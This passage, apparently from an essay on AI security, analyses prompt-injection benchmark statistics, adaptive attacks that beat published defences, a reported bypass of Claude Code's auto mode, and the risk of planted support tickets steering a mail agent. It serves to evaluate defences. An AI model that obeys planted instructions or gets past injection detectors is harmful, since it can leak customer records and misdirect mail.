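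How much safety does a zero prove? If *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With *n* = 720, the upper limit is 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are not independent, because a model that resists the planted text once will usually resist it again. If the scenarios are the independent units, *n* is 72 and the upper limit is about 4%. Ji and colleagues likewise calculated their margins of error from prompts instead of single actions.

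*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports results from a different benchmark, which show how far repeated attempts are from independent. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed in 38% of cases, but the measured figure was 20.0%. For Opus 5, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases. That still leaves some risk, because an attacker gets another attempt each time an employee opens a planted ticket.

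The 4% applies only to attacks like the 72 in the test. Trajectory Labs tuned those against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, and didn't retune them for the models it tested. The agents read tool results as text in some scenarios and used a browser through screenshots in others, but Anthropic describes no case in which one agent passed an instruction to another. For a support desk, the test is evidence that current Claude models are hard to mislead with text they read themselves, but it doesn't measure the error rate at step 6, where the mail agent gets its instructions from another agent.

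### Attackers who adapt

Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed far more often than fixed test sets suggest. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found this with 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The size of the gap varies. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptive attacks raised the average success rate against a set of defences from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small model, and by 11.5 percentage points on another. In August 2026 the researcher Johann Rehberger reported defeating Claude Code's auto mode, according to Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*.

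A failed attempt to adapt an attack is weak evidence that a detector is robust. *RAISED* describes an automated attack search on its own model that never had a successful attack to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence that the model would withstand such attacks.

A fixed test set is still the right way to measure false positives, which don't depend on the attacker, and to notice when an update has broken a check. The miss rate it gives is better treated as the lowest one to expect. If the real rate against a determined attacker were 50% instead of 5.7%, staff would still read about 4,000 false alarms per million calls, and the detector would stop five of the ten thefts. The damage from the other five would depend on how many records the ticket agent could read and whom the mail agent could write to.
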